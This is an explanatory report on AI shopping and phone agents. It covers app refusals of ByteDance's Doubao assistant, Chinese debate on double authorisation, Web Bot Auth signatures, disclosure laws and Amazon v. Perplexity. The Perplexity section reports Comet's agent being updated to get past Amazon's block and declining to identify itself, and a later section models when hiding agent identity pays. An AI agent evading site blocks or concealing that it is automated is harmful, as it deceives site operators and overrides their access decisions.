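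Tencent and Alibaba account for 57% of the entries, and their refusals may cover more apps than the table lists, because ByteDance marked both companies' entries "including but not limited to". Counting entries also treats a camera app as equal to WeChat. Most of the apps that people in China use for messages, shopping, food, maps and money are on the list.

Eight days later the list had grown to 166. ifeng's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026) reports 22 new apps, including the ride-hailing service Didi, the carrier Air China and the recruitment site Zhaopin. Hailing a car to the office was one of the tasks in ByteDance's launch video. The total rose by fewer than 22 because ByteDance had merged the financial apps into a single entry. ByteDance now restricts the assistant itself in banking, trust, payment, online finance and credit apps, so banks no longer need to refuse it.

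The refusals apply only to the assistant. Jiemian News' *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* points out that owners can still install all of these apps and use them by hand. But the assistant can't compare the price of a kettle on Taobao and Pinduoduo, so the owner has to open both apps and do it. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, writes that models can now drive a smartphone, but so far apps mostly won't let them.

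Yan had claimed in September that 90% of the most-used apps gradually came to support the first phone's assistant. That is hard to reconcile with the list. "Support" may mean only that the assistant could operate those apps, whether or not their makers had agreed to it.

### A robots.txt for apps?

People in the industry compare SAEP with robots.txt, the text file that lists which pages of a website search engines and other crawlers should leave alone. The comparison fits SAEP's default, because a crawler that finds no robots.txt normally proceeds. A website can also use the file to bar crawlers from some pages and not others.

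Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so a crawler can ignore it. On the two Nubia phones, the operating system enforces the app's declaration, which makes SAEP the stronger control where it applies.

However, SAEP declarations go to ByteDance and cover only ByteDance's assistant, whereas a website can put one robots.txt on its own server for any crawler to read. If Huawei, Xiaomi and Honor each adopted their own protocol, a developer would have to send the same refusal to each company and check that each had carried it out. A malicious program would not check for a refusal at all. For SAEP to become equivalent to robots.txt, apps would need a common format for their declarations, and other assistants would have to respect it.

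### WeChat's own channel

Tencent and Alibaba did not explain their refusals, but both are building other ways for AI to use their services. In June 2026 WeChat began letting developers open their mini-programs, the small apps that run inside WeChat, to AI. The first testers included the retailer JD.com, Meituan, KFC, Didi and the travel agency Ctrip. According to Fu, a developer can either authorise AI to use an existing mini-program or write functions specially for AI.

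Tencent is also working with phone makers, including Honor, on a channel that lets a phone's assistant use some of WeChat's functions. In this method, called A2A (agent to agent), the assistant sends a request to software on WeChat's side instead of pressing WeChat's buttons. Alipay has a comparable portal, Zhixiabao, which gives agents access to services such as food delivery.

Like the functions that Android apps can declare to an assistant, these channels give the app company back much of the control it had with an API. They also let the company decide which assistants can use them. Sacks recounts that just before the M153 came out, WeChat users reported that Tencent might have stopped Huawei's assistant from starting calls. Phone owners can use the official channel only if their phone maker has an agreement with Tencent, and then only for the functions Tencent has chosen.

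Guo Tianxiang, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Chinese reporters that everyone involved wants to keep the initiative. ByteDance wants people to start with Doubao and let it pick the app, while Tencent wants them to start in WeChat. If Doubao chooses the cheapest kettle on Taobao, Taobao still makes the sale but loses the chance to show the customer advertisements beforehand.

### Double authorisation

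The legal argument is about whether an agent needs the platform's consent as well as the user's. Some Chinese legal scholars say it does not, and *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (Ning 宁, 2026) reports on a symposium on the subject, held at Fudan University in Shanghai shortly before the second phone went on sale.

They mainly argue that an agent is a tool. Zhai Wei of East China University of Political Science and Law said that agents do not yet have much will of their own, so an agent that carries out an instruction is expressing the user's will. Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan concludes that the legal effects belong to the user, whatever technique the agent uses. On this view, a person who may tap "Order" may also have software tap it for them. Participants also cited a US appeals court's ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

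China's Civil Code and its Personal Information Protection Law give people some control over their own data, including a right to move it between services. Zhai also infers that they may send an agent to fetch it. This argument is stronger for an agent that reads a customer's past orders than for one that places a new order, which involves more than moving data. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University argues that double authorisation would restrict everyday use and make agents much more expensive to develop. Qu Ran of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences says a consumer's right to choose includes comparing and sorting products, and that a platform should not take away a tool for doing so merely because it is AI.

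Hardly anyone at the symposium thought user consent should settle every question. Bao Dingyurui of Renmin University suggested treating what an agent does on a user's instructions as the user's own action, with a possible exception for public safety and for major personal or property interests. Li Shigang of Fudan objected that people disagree widely about what counts as major, and that a vague exception would make transactions less certain. The participants broadly agreed that platforms should not demand a second authorisation for ordinary tasks, but that financial tasks needed an extra safeguard.

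The apps and banks can reasonably reply that consent covers only the person who gives it, and much of what an assistant can see or affect belongs to others. A WeChat user can let Doubao read a group chat, but the other members have not agreed to that. Players of *Honor of Kings* have not agreed to compete against software. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University warns that a system-level assistant brings together information that used to be scattered among many apps, so a single leak could expose all of it.

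Banks cannot tell an agent's transfer from the customer's own. Industry insiders describe three worries in China Ningbo Net's *豆包手机助手：主动对银行、支付等金融类应用限制相关的操作能力* (2026). Money sent by mistake is hard to recover. An assistant that records the screen may capture notifications and one-time codes along with the page it needs. And no settled rule determines how the bank, the customer, the AI company and the phone maker would share a loss. A bank that expects to face the customer's complaint has reason to want a say in whether agents can use its app.

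These points justify refusing some actions better than they justify refusing an entire app. The privacy of a group chat is a reason to keep Doubao out of messages, but not obviously out of every page in WeChat. It is even less clear how an assistant endangers other people by looking up a route in Amap or asking DeepSeek a question. DeepSeek and Kimi may not want to pay for answers that appear under a competitor's name. SAEP would have let these companies refuse page by page, so the breadth of the refusals suggests that commercial interests played a large part. Two lawyers at the Fudan symposium, Jiang Guoqiang and Mei Zhen, thought that commercial interests were the real reason and that companies often cited security in public.

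ByteDance is not neutral either, since its own apps were open to the assistant from the first day. Whatever the law turns out to require, ByteDance has in practice accepted double authorisation for any app that objects. Under the scholars' position, the customer's wish would be enough for Doubao to order from Meituan, but ByteDance's protocol lets Meituan refuse.

### What Chinese rules require so far

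On the day the M153 went on sale, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, an industry body, published the guidelines that bear most directly on the question. They bar agents from getting around an app's verification measures by simulating user behaviour. That would cover an agent that solves a CAPTCHA or enters a one-time code. It less clearly covers an agent that fills a shopping basket after the owner has logged in, since there may be no verification left to get around. Lv and colleagues noted at the time that setting up a system of double authorisation would take longer.

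The government let the phones go on sale while the argument continued. Shortly after the first launch, industry contacts in Beijing told Sacks that regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding whether to intervene. On 1 September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave the NaviX Ultra its network access licence, which a phone needs before it can be sold. The licence lets the phone connect to a network but does not oblige WeChat to accept the assistant.

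Zhai argues that a dominant platform that refuses outside agents without good reason risks breaking the Anti-Monopoly Law, and that the Anti-Unfair Competition Law's ban on malicious incompatibility could also apply. Both laws apply only after a platform has acted, and Jiang pointed out that dominance is difficult to prove in a Chinese court. He preferred the approach of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on large platforms in advance.

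ByteDance could also be sued. Chinese courts have decided many disputes over data scraping, and an app company could try to extend those precedents to screen automation. Chi Cheng of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons advised against applying them mechanically. He rejected the ideas that every circumvention is illegal and that anything a user wants is legitimate. He proposed that courts consider how much the assistant benefits users, whether a milder technical solution exists, and whether the assistant damages competition as a whole. He also proposed dividing tasks by risk. The agent could handle bookings and searches, but the user would have to perform or separately confirm any disposal of assets, and the provider would keep complete logs.

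Some symposium participants worried about criminal law, because China punishes illegally acquiring data from computer systems. They wanted prosecutors to stay out of commercial disputes between platforms and act only in serious cases, such as maliciously evading security controls on a large scale, stealing protected data or disrupting a system.

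## Agents that identify themselves, and the laws on disclosure

ByteDance can enforce an app's refusal to give an assistant access because its phone software can identify the assistant making the request. A website can identify an agent only if the agent or its provider supplies that information. Websites have long relied on robots.txt, which lists what automated visitors may access, and the user-agent string, which names the visitor's software. But a visitor can ignore robots.txt and copy another program's user-agent string.

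### Robots.txt and the user-agent string

A robots.txt file lists rules for particular crawlers by name. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9309 in 2022. The IETF noted that the rules are not access control, but many websites still use the file to state their position on AI. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, in July 2025.

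These rules suit crawlers that collect pages for a company's own use. Companies whose agents visit a page at a user's request often say the file does not apply to those agents. Perplexity, for example, argues that its assistants "work just like a human assistant", according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents by Leon Staufer and colleagues. Google's agents browse under the name Google-Agent. Search Engine Journal advises that site owners who want to restrict these agents use a login or server-side blocking, as they would for a human visitor.

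The user-agent string is a line of text in each web request that names the browser or program. The sender can write anything there. Chrome's string still begins with "Mozilla/5.0" and mentions Safari, because websites once sent better pages to browsers with those names. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent built on Chromium may likewise need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, even if its provider wants websites to recognise it.

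Some providers also publish their agents' network addresses. But a provider that rents servers shares its addresses with the cloud company's other customers, and buying its own addresses is expensive.

### One signed request

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, identifies an agent by a cryptographic signature instead of a name that others can copy. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that the IETF published as RFC 9421 in 2024. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret, and publishes the public one in a directory at a fixed location on its website.

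Suppose a cloud agent whose provider owns the domain agent.example opens a kettle's page at shop.example at 10:00. Its request includes the following information:

| Part of the signed request | Value in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | agent.example | Shows the shop where to find the public key |
| Covered parts | The shop's domain, the method (GET, which fetches a page), the page's path and the Signature-Agent entry | Fixes what the agent has signed |
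| Created and expires | 10:00 and 10:05 | Limits how long the signature is valid |
| Key ID | A fingerprint of the public key | Picks one key from the directory |
| Nonce | A random value | Lets the shop spot a copied signature |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Marks the signature's purpose |

The agent's software writes the covered parts and the settings out as a short text, B, and calculates the signature:

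s = Sign(private key, B)

The shop rebuilds B from the request it received. It gets the public key from agent.example, or uses a stored copy, and calculates:

Verify(public key, B, s)

The check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly that text. If anyone has replaced the path to the kettle page with the path to the checkout, the shop's B differs from the agent's and the check fails.

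The shop then applies its own policy, which might allow agent.example 20 pages a minute but block it from the checkout. It can answer an unsigned request with an error that asks for a signature. Many shops would leave the checking to the security company that already filters their traffic.

This example is stricter than the draft requires. An agent may sign only the shop's domain, and anyone who obtains that signature can attach it to any other request to the same shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The nonce helps only if the shop records the nonces it has seen. The draft also doesn't require agents to sign the body of a request, which in an order could contain the quantity and the delivery address. An agent can add a digest of the body, a short code that changes if the body does.

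A stolen private key is harder to deal with. The provider can remove the public key from its directory, but shops will accept the thief's signatures until their stored copies of the directory expire.

### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at agent.example. If the shop recognises the domain's owner, it in effect knows which organisation signed. A signature from an unfamiliar domain is less informative, since anyone can register a domain and sign every request correctly. A blocked provider can also start again under another domain. Meunier and Major accept these limits because they designed the protocol for honest agents whose operators want them to be recognised.

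Curated lists can help shops deal with agents whose names they don't recognize. In October 2025, Cloudflare published a format for lists of agents' key directories, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Whoever maintains such a list still has to decide which agents belong on it.

A valid signature is not evidence of good conduct or of the customer's consent. Xu and Li warn that it doesn't even show that a language model is involved.

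A missing signature also doesn't show that the visitor is human. Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about a sender from the lack of a signature.

The signature also groups all of a provider's customers together. If 50,000 people use the same cloud agent, a limit on agent.example treats them as one caller. If one of them is a scalper, the shop may have to block all 50,000 to stop him. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) attributes this problem to intermediaries that hide the user from the website. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a new Hashed User ID, a scrambled code that stands in for the original ID, lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. With these codes, the shop could give each customer's agent its own limit without learning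 the customer's name.

### A draft behind schedule

The IETF formed a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. Its charter (IETF, *WG Action*, 2025) covers AI agents that act for users, but not methods for authenticating those users or for spotting bots that don't take part. The group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026.

The plan met resistance within two weeks. At a meeting in Montréal, several engineers asked what problem the group was trying to solve, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations to discuss that instead. One chair said many in the room disagreed with the charter, according to the IETF (2025) minutes.

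The document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group adopted Meunier and Major's text as its working draft on 1 September 2026, five months after the original deadline for finished specifications. The text may still change a good deal. Companies have started using the protocol anyway, so some agents send older versions of the headers.

### Who signs, and who checks

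At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index that signed its requests. The index contains several other figures on disclosure:

- Seven agents had published a stable user-agent string and a list of network addresses.
- Six used strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses.
- For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or to third parties, that they were AI.
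- For 16, they found no clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access.

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* explains that Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the agents. So an agent with no documented practice may still identify itself. Thirteen of the 30 agents are office automation platforms, and some of these reach websites only through other companies' tools. The share of agents that sign would therefore be somewhat higher among those that visit online shops, though still small.

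More agents now sign their requests. Google added Google-Agent to its documentation in March 2026 and instructions for checking its signatures in May, according to Google's *Changelog* (2026). Google still calls the signing experimental and signs only some of the agent's requests (Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*). *AI agent bots*, a directory by the security company Fingerprint, also lists signed agents from AGI Inc, Amazon's cloud division and Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents to use.

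The most important case is Meta's Muse, the busiest agent in HUMAN Security's October figures. Rijo reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed that Meta had begun signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October. Segura interprets this as a test, but Meta had not announced it. DataDome now checks the signatures, but Segura saw them on only a relatively small number of Meta's requests, so the company still relies on browser fingerprints for the rest.

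Cloudflare also checks signatures, and Google tells site owners that other infrastructure companies supporting the protocol probably check them automatically. A small shop may therefore get the check without writing any code. But if most of the busiest agent's requests are unsigned, the shop can't yet block unsigned agents without also blocking most of the honest ones.

### Signatures for agents that pay

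Card networks have extended the idea to purchases. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. Visa vets and registers an agent, which then signs its requests to shops using the same method as Web Bot Auth. A tag in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. The agent can also send signed details that help the shop recognise a returning customer.

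Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent and to the customer's permission. Its framework for shops uses Web Bot Auth to recognise registered agents.

These schemes fill two gaps in the basic protocol. A company with a reason to prevent fraud has examined the agent, and the bank that issued the card can check whether the customer approved its use. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a separate scheme that Mastercard and American Express support, goes further on consent by letting a customer sign a particular basket and price, much as European bank customers approve a payee and an amount.

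The schemes cover purchases, so they do little about agents that send messages, hold stock or load a page every five minutes. An agent can also avoid them. If a customer has saved a card with the shop, an agent in the customer's session can click "Buy now", and the shop will charge the card as it would for any other order.

### Agents in ordinary browsers

The agents that have started signing their requests run mostly on their providers' servers, where the private key can stay secret. An agent that runs on the user's computer has no equally safe place to keep the provider's key. If every copy of a browser extension contained the same key, someone would eventually extract it, as people extracted keys from DVD players, and could then sign any request in the provider's name.

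The provider could keep the key and have each agent ask its server for a signature, but every signed request would then need an extra trip to the server. If the signature covered the full path, the provider would also receive the address of every page the agent opened. Alternatively, each customer's device could have its own key, but websites could use that key to recognise the customer. Meunier and Major forbid keys tied to a particular person.

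Even if the key were safe, it would be hard to tell which requests to sign. In a local agent's browser, the customer may choose a kettle, let the agent fill in the address, then correct the postcode and click "Buy". Opening a page can set off dozens of automatic requests for pictures and scripts. If the browser signed everything, the shop would treat the customer as an agent, but signing only the agent's requests would require keeping track of who had caused each one.

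Local agents also have less reason to sign their requests, because those requests already look like the customer's. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) expects some agents to sign their requests and others to be indistinguishable from a logged-in customer.

He recommends checking both the agent and the action. A service would verify who sent the agent and what the customer allowed. It would also cap spending, ask the customer again before anything unusual or irreversible, issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the action. His checklist includes the rule "No signature, no entry", which works only on agents that identify themselves. An undeclared agent in a customer's browser avoids the signature check, but the spending cap still applies.

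### What the law requires

If providers won't identify their agents voluntarily, a law could require them to. But the main disclosure laws were written to protect people from mistaking software for a human, not to help websites recognise their visitors.

| Law | Who must disclose | To whom | When | Does a website count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider, through the system's design | People who interact directly with the AI system | At the first interaction at the latest, unless it is obvious | No |
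| California's bot law (in force since 2019) | Anyone using a bot to deceive in order to promote a sale or influence a vote | A person in California, including a company | No set time; clear disclosure removes liability | Possibly, but rarely in practice |
| Utah's AI disclosure law, as amended in 2025 | Businesses using generative AI with consumers | The consumer | When clearly asked; at the start of high-risk dealings in licensed professions | No |
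| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | Anyone using a chatbot or similar technology to trade with consumers | The consumer | When a reasonable consumer might think it is human | No |

Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amendment that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems left it in force. Breaches can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But the duty is owed to natural persons, not web servers, so an agent that only clicks through a shop's pages doesn't have to identify itself under this article.

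When the agent contacts a person, however, such as a marketplace seller it asks about a used kettle or a shop employee it reaches through live chat, that person may be entitled to know that they are dealing with AI. A provider could argue that the article covers only systems "intended to interact directly" with people, and that it designed the agent to interact with its customer and with websites. That argument is weak if the agent's advertised abilities include writing to sellers.

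California's law comes closer to covering websites, because it defines "person" to include companies. But it applies only if the user intends to mislead the other side about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and encourage a sale or purchase or influence a vote. Failing to mention that an agent placed an order does not meet that test. The law also defines a bot as an account whose actions are all, or substantially all, automated, so a customer's own account that an agent uses now and then would seldom qualify.

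A better case would be an agent that ran its own marketplace account, posed as a human buyer and invented a rival offer to get a lower price. Even then, the victim would probably be the seller rather than the marketplace's operator.

The Utah and Maine laws apply to businesses' software, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot, but not to an agent that a customer uses to deal with the shop.

A law can protect websites from automation without requiring software to identify itself. The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 bans getting around a ticket seller's security measures or purchase limits for events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It doesn't require disclosure, and an agent that buys two tickets within the seller's rules doesn't break it. For most sites, any duty to disclose has to come from a contract, such as the terms under which Amazon wanted Perplexity's Comet to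 identify itself.

### When honesty costs access

Without a legal duty, a provider will compare what happens to agents that declare themselves with what happens to those that don't. Let b be the chance that a site turns away a declared agent, d the chance that it detects an undeclared one, and c the chance that it turns the agent away after detecting it. If access is all that matters, declaring pays only when

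b < d × c

HUMAN Security's customers blocked 21.9% of agent traffic in August, which gives a rough estimate of b, although the figure also covers agents that the company recognised without their identifying themselves. If the estimate is about right, and sites turn away every undeclared agent they detect, they must detect more than a fifth of undeclared agents before agents get better access by declaring themselves. In Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare's free controls fell far short of that rate, stopping only one agent, which had probably identified itself.

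On a site with defences like those, d is close to zero for most agents, so an agent is better off not identifying itself if doing so carries any appreciable risk of a block. But signing does not always lead to a block. ChatGPT Agent, which is known for signing its requests, got through in the same test.

The comparison helps explain which providers sign their agents' requests. A large provider's cloud agent often comes from addresses that websites can recognise, so signing reveals little more about it. Signing also protects the provider against impostors and may keep its agent from being blocked along with other customers of the same cloud company. A local agent has more to lose by signing, because sites can't otherwise tell it from its customer.

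Platforms can encourage agents to identify themselves by offering benefits in return. Shopify, for example, lets agents that sign their requests open a checkout through its API. A shop could also give these agents a higher rate limit or fewer CAPTCHAs. The benefits have to be better than what an agent can get without identifying itself, since it can already use the whole shop through a logged-in browser.

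Access for agents that identify themselves also has to last. Once a provider signs its agents' requests, any website can later block those agents with a single rule. Shops that want agents to identify themselves would need to commit to some level of access, much as European law requires banks to admit licensed firms. Otherwise each shop can profit from other shops' tolerance while blocking agents whenever they send business to a rival.

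### The case for anonymous visitors

Privacy advocates raise a different objection, that websites shouldn't always know who is visiting. At the Montréal meeting, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, sending a bot to check what price an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it a lower price. Samuel Schlesinger agreed that letting a site block Consumer Reports would be bad.

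Others worried about small operators. Alissa Cooper said commercial companies would be fine, and that the group should focus on well-meaning independents with few resources. Mark Nottingham, who spoke for the original motivation behind the work, acknowledged that reputations would build up over time and could concentrate bots among a few companies. Gillmor feared that websites and bots would keep fighting each other as before, and that Web Bot Auth would only add a fast lane for rich providers.

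Cooper also questioned whether identity was the right thing to check, since site operators mostly care how a bot behaves. A known company's agent can overload a server, while an unknown researcher's bot may load only ten pages a day.

If an agent gave every website the same hashed user ID for a customer, the websites could combine their records of that person. Using a different ID for each site would prevent this and still let a shop block one abusive customer.

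### Proving good standing without a name

Eric Rescorla, another critic at the Montréal meeting, has since proposed an alternative. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes credentials that let a site confirm that an agent belongs to an approved group without learning which member it is. The working group scheduled 40 minutes for this draft in July 2026, the same as for the signing draft (IETF agenda, 2026).

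The scheme works as follows:

1. The agent's operator registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether it meets a published policy. The policy might require the operator to be a registered company or to pay $100. The anchor issues a signed endorsement.
2. On its first visit to a shop, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. It proves that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor.
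3. The proof includes a code calculated for that shop and time period. If the agent tries to use the endorsement there again in the same period, the same code appears and the shop refuses.
4. The shop, or a service working for it, issues a credential with a usage limit. The agent presents the credential on later requests, and the shop can't link those requests to one another.

Suppose an anchor has endorsed 1,000 agents and the shop allows each of them 100 page loads a day. The shop can enforce the limit without knowing which agent is which. An agent that uses up its 100 loads has to wait, while the others can continue.

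In exchange, the shop gives up the ability to ban one agent by name or review what a particular agent did last week. If one of the 1,000 agents misbehaves within its limit, the shop has to tighten the rule for all of them or stop accepting the anchor. An operator may also be able to collect several endorsements if registration is cheap. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge these limits and warn that their draft has not had a serious security analysis. One of the components they planned to use seemed to lack the shop-specific code that the third step needs.

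Anonymous credentials would only partly solve Gillmor's problem. The shop could no longer tell the Consumer Reports bot from other bots, but if the anchor endorsed only bots, the shop could still show them all a different price than it shows people. To prevent that, the same anchors would have to vouch for both people and agents, as in the PACT design that Cloudflare and the browser makers are developing. The price check would then work, because the shop couldn't tell from the credential whether a person or an agent was looking at the kettle.

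## Amazon v. Perplexity and the question of who accesses a site

Amazon asked Perplexity to have its shopping agent identify itself, and Perplexity refused. Amazon sued, and the case led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether an agent's maker breaks anti-hacking law when the agent works in a customer's account against the site owner's wishes. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that Perplexity probably had not broken the law, because the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers.

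### How Comet shops

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the two work together. If a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks for a kettle, they do the following:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
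2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the customer's instruction.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with the next step, such as clicking a particular button.
4. The Assistant clicks the button, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers exchange data only with the customer's computer, but the screenshots they receive can show pages that Amazon prepared for the customer alone.

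### A year of requests to stop

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents about a year before the lawsuit. Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself in its user-agent string, but Perplexity declined because Amazon could then have blocked the Assistant.

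PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what happened next. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September, then sent a cease-and-desist letter, and sued on 4 November.

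Amazon wanted to choose which outside agents could shop in its store and on what terms, rather than exclude them all on principle. In August 2025 it had also used robots.txt to restrict software from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. But its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that Amazon was "having conversations" with possible partners, as PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports.

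### The anti-hacking law and three precedents

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, makes it a crime to break into computers and lets some victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what Amazon had to prove:

- Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
- It had no authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
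- It obtained information by doing so.
- The computer was a "protected computer", a term that covers practically any computer connected to the internet.
- The access caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Amazon also sued under a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

The closest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power offered one dashboard for several social networks. Users gave Power their Facebook logins, which it used to send messages through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter telling Power to stop and blocked its network addresses, so Power switched to new ones. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power acted without authorisation after receiving the letter, even though its users had given it permission. The court reasoned that a bank could turn away a man who arrived with a shotgun to open a friend's safe deposit box, even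 if the friend had lent him the key.

Later decisions narrowed the law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a number-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can bar access or only a technical barrier can.

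In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles was probably not acting "without authorization", since anybody could view those pages without getting past a login or similar barrier.

All three decisions concerned what the defendant was allowed to do, and nobody had seriously disputed who was accessing the computer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court in *Power Ventures* assumed, without much analysis, that Power was the one accessing the computer.

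### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The order barred Perplexity from using agents in password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data its agents had collected there.

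Chesney treated Amazon's permission as separate from the customer's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, on her reasoning, an agent that keeps accessing a website after the site has prohibited it may be breaking the law, even if the user has allowed the access. This is the American version of the double authorisation that Chinese scholars have debated.

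Her reasoning followed *Power Ventures* closely. Like Power, Perplexity had its users' consent, had received a letter, and had got around a technical block. But Power's own systems had sent messages through Facebook, while Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon.

The injunction never took effect. Chesney delayed it for seven days, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

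### The Ninth Circuit's answer

At the June hearing, one of the three appeal judges worried about "unintended consequences" if the court upheld the injunction (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*). The panel vacated the injunction on 4 August.

The panel first found that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. For this finding, the panel relied on a description of Comet in a brief by EFF, the digital rights group. According to EFF, the panel said this description "articulates the nature of the system most clearly".

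The panel then asked whether Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers indirectly, by using the Assistant as a tool. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* quotes the panel's reasoning at length. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court had defined access as "the act of entering a computer system itself" or a part of it. The panel held that the customer enters Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter it by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

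The Assistant itself could not violate the CFAA either. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The panel read "whoever" as referring to a person and considered the Assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

That point alone does not clear Perplexity, because people can use tools to break into computers, and a company counts as a person under this law. Techdirt cites Robert Morris, who was convicted under the CFAA for a self-spreading program he released in 1988. No other person directed that program's access to computers, whereas a Comet customer starts each task, and the panel attributed the access to that customer.

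It is debatable whether who starts the task should matter most. Perplexity's servers choose the clicks that carry out the customer's task, and Amazon argued that this made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Perplexity compared the Assistant to ordinary browser features that act for a user, such as address autofill. The comparison understates what the Assistant does, because autofill does not decide which product to buy. But Amazon had to show that Perplexity entered Amazon's computers, and choosing the clicks is not obviously the same as entering them.

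The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had caused the messages to go out on Facebook. It also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which the judge found that a browser extension was not accessing Facebook's servers when it collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant is more active than that extension, since its clicks make the browser send new requests, but neither company's own servers contacted the website.

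Because the CFAA is also a criminal law, the panel applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in favour of the defendant. It worried that if Perplexity were guilty of hacking, its customers might be guilty of conspiracy or aiding and abetting. The panel doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with this browser.

Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason. The state defines access more broadly, but the panel still looked for the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

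The panel decided that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether Perplexity was authorised to do so. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a customer's consent is enough to authorise access. *Power Ventures* remains good law in the Ninth Circuit, so a company that itself accesses a website may still need the website's permission as well as the user's.

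### The same purchase through a cloud agent

A cloud agent could buy the same kettle through a browser on its provider's machine. The customer's instruction and the resulting order would be the same, and the model's clicks could be too. But the provider's machine would connect to Amazon directly, so the panel's first question would have the opposite answer. Cooley notes that such a connection might support a finding that the AI company had accessed the site.

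The rulings point to different risks under the CFAA, depending on where the agent runs and which pages it opens.

| | Local agent like Comet | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads public product pages | The customer accesses the site | The provider may be accessing the site, but *hiQ* suggests it needs no authorisation |
| Works in a customer's account after the website has told the provider to stop | The customer accesses the site | The provider is in much the same position as Power Ventures |

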